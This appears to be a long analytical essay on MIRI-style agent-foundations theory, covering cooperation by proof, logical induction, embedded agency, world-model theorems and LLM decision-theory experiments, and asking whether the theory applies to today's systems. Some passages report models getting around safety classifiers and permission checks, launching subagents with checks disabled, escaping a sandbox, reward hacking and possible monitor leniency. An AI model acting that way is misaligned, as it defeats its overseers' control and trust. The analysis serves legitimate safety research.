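Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code before it moves. Game theorists had studied this set-up since the 1980s. One of their solutions was a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that differs from it by a single comment. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

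In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used proof in place of simulation. Their program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

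A FairBot cooperates if its opponent provably does, so when two FairBots meet, both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that they cooperate. It states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves □X → X, where □X means "there is a proof of X", then the system also proves X.

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. From the programs' definitions, □B → A and □A → B.
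2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as X. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

Each FairBot finds the proof, so both cooperate. Neither program has to move first or assume the other is a copy. The argument works even if different people wrote the programs in different languages.

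Löb's theorem, which produces cooperation in one problem, also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor. If a system could prove □X → X for every X, it would prove every X, including the false ones. A consistent agent therefore can't adopt the general principle that whatever its own axioms prove is true.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could safely defect and gain more. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program does.

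| Opponent | Identical-code program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Copy written differently | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Program that always defects | defects | defects | defects |

No program of this kind is best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that rewards the programs another opponent punishes. For example, one opponent in the paper cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with the program that always defects. In richer games, there may be several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently, and the proof method doesn't give them a way to choose one. Barasz and colleagues listed this problem as open, along with games between three or more players. They also pointed out that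 reliable exchange of source code is artificial and that the proof searches could be intractably long. They didn't present the theorems as evidence that a more advanced decision theory is practical, but as "only a demonstration that it is possible".

Some later work dealt with limits on computation. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only through proofs of limited length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the paper in 2019. Caspar Oesterheld avoided proofs altogether with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. However, a program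 that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program 5% of the time.

This result has been used more widely outside MIRI than functional decision theory has. It answered a question that game theorists were already asking, and readers can check the proof without sharing MIRI's view of rationality. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) continues the subject and cites a 2022 paper on it by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Multi-agent AI researchers have used the result too. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through FairBot and the Löb argument. These uses are in research. A frontier developer can't apply the theorem directly, because a trained network's billions of parameters are nothing like a readable program that another system could prove theorems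 about.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a standard for uncertainty about logical facts that, unlike the ordinary laws of probability, a machine with finite time can meet.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false, so a probability of 70% is a price of 70 cents. Each day the reasoner posts new prices, and a separate, slow process publishes more theorems. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. The reasoner is doing well if no trader with a reasonable amount of computing time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

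For example, suppose someone has proved that two statements can't both be true, but the reasoner prices one at 70 cents and the other at 60. A trader sells one share of each for $1.30. At most one share will pay out $1, so the trader keeps at least 30 cents. If the reasoner makes the same kind of mistake every day, the trader's profits grow without limit. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion must therefore eventually stop making that kind of mistake.

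In symbols, let Dₙ be the set of statements proved by day n. Let PC(Dₙ) be the set of "worlds" that remain possible, each one an assignment of true or false to every statement that agrees with Dₙ and with the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Let Tᵢ be a trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of everything the trader holds if W is the true world. The trader exploits the market if the set

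{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound is the limited risk, and the missing upper bound is the unlimited profit. A sequence of prices P₁, P₂, P₃, … is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

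This one condition implies several properties, many of which earlier writers had proposed separately. In the limit, the probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability. Long before then, a logical inductor learns patterns that it can't yet prove. For example, it comes to assign about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, as long as no efficient method predicts such digits, because a trader could make money from any other price. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and treats its later probabilities as more accurate than its present ones.

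The paper also gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. On day n, it takes the first n entries in a list of all efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader. It then finds prices at which this combined trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days those gains add up to less than a dollar, so neither the combined trader nor anyone in the list can exploit the market. Suitable prices always exist because the traders have to respond smoothly to price changes. For a statement like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents", a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price, while one that changes gradually has a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

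Finding the prices is impractically slow. The algorithm tries possible sets of prices and checks each against every combination of truth values for the statements being traded. With 300 statements there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The guarantees also concern only the long run, which a faster search wouldn't change. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the algorithm doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

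Its main audience is logicians and theorists of rationality. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on the theory to design prediction markets for claims that nobody can settle, and calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Machine learning researchers have not taken the theory up in the ten years since it appeared, which counts against Soares's expectation that such a theory would be useful to them.

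### What embedded agency left open

Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both then at MIRI, set out the remaining problems in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which they first published as a series of illustrated posts in 2018. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, can be copied or altered, and is made of parts. The problems fall under four headings: making choices, modeling the world, handing tasks to successors, and keeping the agent's parts aligned with the whole.

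A simple example of a decision problem is an agent offered either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs about what it would get from each and acts on the first comparison it proves. Suppose it first proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so by taking the $5 the agent makes it true that "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing." Löb's theorem shows that such proofs can exist. Functional decision theory needs a way to reason about the option not taken that avoids this problem, and it doesn't have one. Logical induction doesn't provide one either, since it assigns probabilities to statements but doesn't determine what would follow if a false one were true.

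Researchers have made partial progress on other problems. An embedded agent can't hold a complete model of a world larger than itself, yet many proofs about learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. From 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues developed infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case within a set. This lets the agent describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In 2021 Garrabrant published finite factored sets, a way of inferring which variables come before others in time. It can handle variables that are exact functions of one another. Any account of copies and predictors needs such variables, and the usual causal graphs handle them badly.

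In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent that Hutter defined. Researchers had often asserted that AIXI fails when it is part of its own environment. Wyeth and Hutter state several of these failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This is some progress, because later theories now have exact failures to avoid, but it confirms that the problem is still open.

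The work on misaligned parts has had the most influence on AI safety. In 2019 Garrabrant, Evan Hubinger and three others published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They pointed out that training searches for a network that scores well, and that the resulting network may itself search for ways to achieve a goal different from the one it was trained on. They called the task of making the two goals match "inner alignment". Safety researchers at AI companies now use this vocabulary when they test trained models for hidden goals. David Manheim and Garrabrant also classified several ways in which a proxy stops tracking the goal it stood for once someone optimises it.

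People who train and test networks found the concepts in *Risks from Learned Optimization* useful, which is good evidence for deconfusion but weaker evidence for the mathematics. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no new theorems, and a reader can follow it without knowing Löb's theorem or logical induction. Perhaps years of thinking about idealised agents helped its authors see the problem, but the field's most widely used work is also what least resembles the 2014 agenda.

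### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main activity. A workshop it held that April produced the results on cooperation. From 2017 it put much of its effort into a different kind of research that needed more engineering, hired programmers for it and kept most of the findings private. Garrabrant, Demski and others meanwhile continued to work on agent foundations. At the end of 2020, Soares announced that the engineering-heavy research had largely failed and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

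Research then stopped being MIRI's first priority. Introducing the institute's revived newsletter in April 2024, Harlan Stewart wrote that MIRI's new priority was broad public communication and policy change. Its leaders increasingly doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time and saw more hope in an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In June, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

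A sceptic can read this as a judgment on the approach, because the organisation that invented the programme and knew it best stopped funding it. Stewart wrote that MIRI would continue to support various technical programmes and was starting a new team on the technical side of AI governance, so it hadn't stopped funding research altogether. If MIRI's leaders thought that agent foundations only needed more time, which a very long halt would provide, they could have kept a small team working in the hope that the halt would come.

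The other reading, which matches the reason MIRI's leaders gave, is that they doubted there was enough time. According to the June announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic, as AI advanced, about such work yielding significant results soon enough. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible to them that developers could build dangerous AI with few new ideas. MIRI had already given up on its engineering-heavy research, so its pessimism was not confined to theory. Nobody at MIRI withdrew a theorem or claimed that the problems in *Embedded Agency* were badly posed.

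The second reading fits the stated reasons better, but the approach may still be partly to blame. Whether research is "too slow" depends on the deadline and the rate of progress, and the rate depends partly on the approach. Between 2013 and 2024, MIRI's theorists produced definitions and proofs that other theorists respect, and some concepts that safety researchers use, but no method that a developer applies to a frontier system. A graduate who expects advanced AI to take decades can reject MIRI's view of the deadline, but still needs a reason to expect faster progress than in those eleven years, such as better problems or the chance to check definitions against trained networks.

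## Testing whether the theory applies to today's systems

MIRI's theorists judged a result by whether it gave a sensible answer to a puzzle. A graduate who wants to reduce the risk from today's neural networks needs different standards. Three tests are enough, each harder to pass than the one before.

- **Assumptions.** Are the theory's assumptions at least roughly true of a trained network? The proof that two FairBots cooperate fails here, because a trained network has no readable source code.
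- **Prediction.** Does the theory predict something about trained networks that a measurement then confirms? People without the theory must not have expected the same thing anyway.
- **Use.** Does a developer train, test or release a system differently because of the theory?

A theory with false assumptions can still predict well. But a theory that passes only the assumptions test doesn't make anybody safer.

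### Dewey's estimate

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time when advanced AI became possible. He put it at about 20% if the programme had reached a high level of maturity and researchers had done little other alignment work. Accounting for the other alignment research that people would in fact do lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he thought should guide decisions. Both estimates assume that the theory matures. If there is only a one in four chance of that happening in time, 10% becomes 2.5%.

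His main reason was the lack of a precedent. He expected the programme to end in what he called complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning and that theorists choose because the axioms or their consequences are desirable. He had found no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was claiming. He reasoned that if the mature theory were going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to current AI. He also suspected that any approximation practical enough to run might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. A network that learns to predict its inputs may approximate Solomonoff's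 ideal predictor, but describing it that way may not help anyone understand how it works or why it fails.

Few AI researchers supported the programme, and Dewey counted this against it too. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviews, and the views of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, suggested that the work had less potential to reduce risk than other technical research. MIRI's position outside academia could have explained some of the lack of support. Dewey doubted that it explained most of it, because the reviewers described the papers accurately and found some of the work impressive, and because other topics MIRI had proposed, such as building agents that accept correction, had won academic support.

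He reasoned differently about philosophers. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had taken it up. He justified the difference on the grounds that a very small number of philosophers had evaluated the work seriously and rated it highly, while he had heard nothing comparable from AI researchers. The distinction is fair, but it rests on a handful of conversations.

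The fall from 20% to 10% came mainly from Dewey's preferred approach, "learning to reason from humans", which trains AI on reasoning that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed, and the system would check with people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research, especially this approach, was more promising than MIRI's. He quoted Paul Christiano's argument that the system needn't understand people perfectly, because even the vaguest understanding is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. On his argument, a system that is roughly right will ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and they can then correct its remaining mistakes.

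One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his ideas were easier to criticise because he was already writing code. He added that logical inductors have reliability problems like those of machine learning, so MIRI's programme would have to solve them too.

Dewey still wanted somebody to fund the work. Other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so support could make a real difference if it proved important. MIRI could also expand with money alone, while most other safety research needed staff time from the funder. He respected MIRI's researchers enough to think that 1% was too low a probability that their view was closer to the truth than his. He wanted enough research to continue for people to learn whether the theory applied to advanced AI, and he thought MIRI was already about the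 right size for this.

Much of the chance Dewey gave that the theory would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017. Nine years later, frontier systems are still trained networks, though far more capable ones. An updated estimate should therefore drop most of that part, unless there is now evidence that the theory applies to networks.

### Has learning from humans run into trouble?

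Dewey wrote that significant problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about MIRI's programme and more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general. But he already assumes little competing research in his 20% figure, so even if learning from humans failed completely, his estimate would rise only from about 10% to about 20%. He would need evidence that the theory applies to real systems to go higher.

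Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures that include how well they follow their developer's written specification. The graphs are sketches of his intuitions. He also thinks the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes. Developers haven't fully solved dishonesty, vulnerability to adversarial inputs, or reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Barak is most reassured that models have not shown very significant scheming or collusion, because this lets developers use models to monitor other models. He thinks they need to do so because human supervision alone is arguably no longer enough.

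Progress at Anthropic has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, the new model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had found to be about level with the older Opus 4.8. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic found that the new model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subagents with the checks disabled. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. During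 external testing, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning itself on what people demonstrate and approve. Today's reasoning models start from human text, but reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning leads to success, whether or not a person would endorse it. A model that gets around a permission check to finish a job may have learned to do so from rewards for finishing. If so, the problem comes from the part of training that departs from learning from humans, rather than from Dewey's approach.

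Dewey also expected that if ignorance of basic theory was going to cause disasters, it would cause some informative failures early on, and researchers would connect them with the missing theory. Barak has seen early failures but doesn't make that connection. He rejects the idea that "all alignment is missing is one clever idea", and wants to find ways to use more compute to improve honesty, monitoring and adherence to the user's intent, over many rounds of experiments. A theorist can reply that people who lack a theory will naturally propose more experiments. Dewey accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, so early warnings wouldn't help with those.

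The recent evidence should raise Dewey's figure a little, while the fact that AI still relies on trained networks should lower it. These roughly cancel, so about 10% still looks reasonable if the theory matures. Evidence from the trained systems themselves could move the figure much further.

### World models

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a system needs a model of its environment to pursue many different goals, or can manage with learned responses alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, it needs a model. Their theorem is closer to today's systems than most of the work that grew out of MIRI's 2014 agenda.

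The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. In a state s the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), or P for short. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Someone who can give this agent goals and see what it would do can then estimate every transition probability in the environment, with an error no larger than

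√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101. For depth 10,001, it is at most 0.007.

The method is like finding out what a gambler believes by offering a choice of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. The observer asks the agent to try a in s 100 times, with the goal of either reaching s′ at most k times or reaching it more than k times. The agent's first move must indicate which of the two it is attempting. If the true probability is 0.3, "more than k" is the better bet when k is 29 or less, and "at most k" is better when k is 30 or more. As the observer raises k, an agent that is good at achieving goals must therefore switch bets at about 30, which tells the observer that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early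 or late, so the estimate has some error.

The theorem applies only to goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach on its next move, nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from it, so such an agent can do well without a world model.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on failure rates. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This is a success on the prediction test because the result held even when an assumption failed, but only for toy agents.

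A language model working in a company's computer systems is much further from the assumptions. It sees only part of those systems, they change while it works, and nobody can list their states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It allows the agent to see only part of its environment, and to choose at random as long as its failure rate is below one half. Randomness makes the observer's estimates less accurate, but it doesn't let the agent avoid learning about its environment. The paper also assumes less generality, since the agent has to handle only goals with a limited number of parts. The environment still has to be finite with fixed rules, and neither paper measures a language model.

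Richens and colleagues hope developers could extract a world model from a system they don't otherwise understand and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe. The method needs only the system's behaviour and becomes more accurate as the system becomes more capable. But the observer supplies the goals, and much of the worry about alignment concerns goals that a network acquires in training without anyone choosing them. The theorem doesn't reveal those goals. It also doesn't show that a system uses its world model to plan.

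One group of developers has already cited this kind of result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models that simulate environments for AI agents, explains why agents need world models by citing a 2025 proof, evidently this one, that any sufficiently general agent must have learned one. This is weak evidence on the use test, since researchers had been building world models for years and would probably have tried this project without the proof. The project also aims to make agents more capable, so the clearest sign of a developer taking up the theorem comes from capabilities research, which is what worried Dai about theory in general.

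### Consistent preferences

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent is competent, but not that it is rational in the classical sense used by expected utility theory. That theory starts from consistency axioms, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Richens and colleagues point out that current AI agents don't satisfy the axioms.

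Today's language models may be getting closer to the agents the theory describes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then fitted a single utility scale to each model's answers. Larger models' answers fitted such a scale better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This supports theorists' long-standing prediction that more capable systems would behave more like consistent maximisers. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias.

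Critics doubt that the questionnaires measure anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express can shift with small changes in how a question is presented. A forced choice between two outcomes also makes a model pick one even when it has no preference, so a small bias in how it picks can look like a value.

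Even if a model's answers were stable and a utility function fit them well, that wouldn't show that anything inside the model represents those utilities or acts on them. Richens and colleagues observe that someone may be able to assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a policy that chooses its actions at random. It would matter more for safety to test whether utilities fitted to a questionnaire predict what the same model does when it has a long task and real tools, and nobody is asking about its preferences.

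### Newcomb-like choices in language models

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. Some test capability and have an agreed answer, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Others test attitude by asking what the model itself would do. The researchers found that more capable models tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. In a later comparison by the same researchers, the correlation between capability and rejecting causal decision theory's answers was about 0.8 across all the models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

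Nobody has established why more capable models tend to favour one-boxing. They may be better at following the argument for it, or Anthropic may have trained its models on more text from the online forums where people favour that argument. General capability still predicted a model's attitude after the researchers controlled for how well it understood the particular scenario. This is evidence against the explanation that every model has the same bias and capable ones apply it more accurately. Framing also matters. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked plainly and only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

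Functional decision theory agrees with evidential decision theory on most of the questions, so these results don't favor it over evidential decision theory. Emery Cooper examined the cases where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with evidential decision theory. Sixteen came from questions that were poor measures. In 13 of the other 17, the two theories give the same advice, so the model was departing from both. One of the poor questions was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that behaves more as causal decision theory recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the causal answer but may reflect only a view about when an assistant has to speak up.

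How a model plays a game is better evidence than its opinion of a theory. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player and ran ten trials at each score. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every recent model defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the nine, mixed the two moves at every score.

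The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mostly presented cooperation as the best way to increase their own payoff, and rarely mentioned the good of both players. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar reasoners would make the same choice, in up to 96% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, which is the causal argument for defecting.

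Kundu and colleagues then wrote down a theory of this behaviour. In it, a player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b, and otherwise carry on as before. Suppose that a player who cooperates gives up 2 and the other player gains 3. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defection keeps that 2 but expects to lose 3b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least ⅔. When b is 0, the theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's choice as fixed, so both defect. When b is 1, each player reasons about an exact copy, and the players must settle on the best result they can get by acting alike.

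Between these extremes, they can fall short of that best result by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs, where n is now the number of players. That is 5% for two players who are 95% similar but 37% for ten such players, so the guarantee weakens quickly as players are added. In the experiments too, similarity produced much less cooperation when there were more than two players.

The theory predicts the models' choices fairly well. When Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, the choices changed roughly as the theory implies, and the match was closer when the models reasoned more. But they designed the theory to capture behaviour they had already seen, so the test would have been more demanding if they had published the theory first.

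Some of their other results suggest that several models were not weighing the evidence carefully. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Whether the score came from moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests made little difference, and some models cooperated less when the same information was presented as a measure of difference. A careful evidential reasoner would consider whether the score had anything to do with choices in this game. These models may instead have learned a familiar argument about similar players from their training text and repeated it whenever the word "similarity" appeared.

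In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that played games on the models' behalf and could take the opponent's program into account. Some of the programs cooperated, while others used deceptive strategies. These programs are short and readable, unlike the networks that wrote them, so the assumptions behind the work on cooperation by proof hold here. That work would matter in practice if companies began to let their AI systems make agreements through programs that both sides could read.

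Theorists can also build agents from the theory instead of looking for it in networks that others have trained. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does this with the infra-Bayesian approach developed by Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues, and uses Newcomb's problem as one of its examples. Success would show that the mathematics can produce a working learner, but not that the theory describes a language model. Developers would also still need a reason to replace methods that scale well.

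Decision theory has come closest to meeting the use test at Anthropic, which included the question set in its evaluation of Opus 4.7. But running the questions falls short of acting on the results, and Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* lists no section on decision theory in its table of contents.

Monitoring could give developers a stronger reason to care. Barak's optimism depends on models being willing to report on one another. When Kundu and colleagues let models read each other's reasoning and judge the similarity for themselves, the models consistently rated each other as highly similar and cooperated more reliably than when the score came from a fixed formula. A monitor also reads the reasoning of the model it checks. Nobody has shown that a sense of similarity makes a monitor more lenient, and a one-shot game with stated payoffs is very different from a security review. But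 a developer could test for this now, and finding that monitors are more lenient toward models they consider similar would be a reason to use a different kind of model as the monitor.

### An early contributor's view

In a comment on Ngo's *What just happened?*, a reader objected to his praise for agent foundations. The reader had joined the field very early, and Barasz and colleagues cite this person for the main result in their paper on cooperation by proof. The reader loved the work but disliked overselling it. They doubted that the field has much to do with aligning the AIs now being developed, described it as "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserves money or prestige.

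This carries some weight because it goes against the commenter's own interest. It also matches the record for most of MIRI's theory, including the cooperation result, which applies to today's systems only through the programs they write. It is less convincing about the newer work. Richens and colleagues started from the observation that trained agents can achieve many different goals and worked out what must follow, without relying on axioms of ideal rationality that the agents break. Kundu and colleagues measured first and theorised afterwards. Researchers who use singular learning theory, or who look for belief states inside networks, also start from trained systems. A graduate who wants to do theory that bears on existing AI has better prospects starting there too, and will need to be able to run the experiments or have a close colleague who can.

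## Whether there is time, and whether AI will do the research

A theory of agents reduces risk only if it is ready while people can still act on it. A graduate who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish in about 2032. MIRI's theorists worked for eleven years without producing a method that developers apply to frontier systems, so the graduate could easily need another ten to turn a first result into a usable method. The method would then arrive in the early 2040s. It could come sooner if the field finds better problems to work on, or if AI does part of the work.

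### The forecasts

Published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives the latest dates, which Lee (2026) compares with other forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give dates in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) includes the Metaculus figures for early 2026.

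| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus (TechBullion) | AGI | 25% chance by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
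| Ord | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Expert panel (Lee) | AI beats the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |

To resolve the main Metaculus question, a single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. As of July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032. The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel thought that was about 80% likely, so its members in effect gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

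Differences in definition can't explain most of the spread. Automating all white-collar work is about as demanding as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds before 2028, so they and the panel disagree about how soon it will happen. Recent experience favours people who expect fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored past forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to make the panel's date earlier, though 18 months of results is a weak test of a forecast for 2050.

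The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of a report published on 5 November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

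Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4%. Most of their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

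METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The kind of task in the index matters particularly to theorists, because if AI is improving fastest where answers are easy to check, these forecasts may be too early for work that is hard to check, which includes much of agent foundations.

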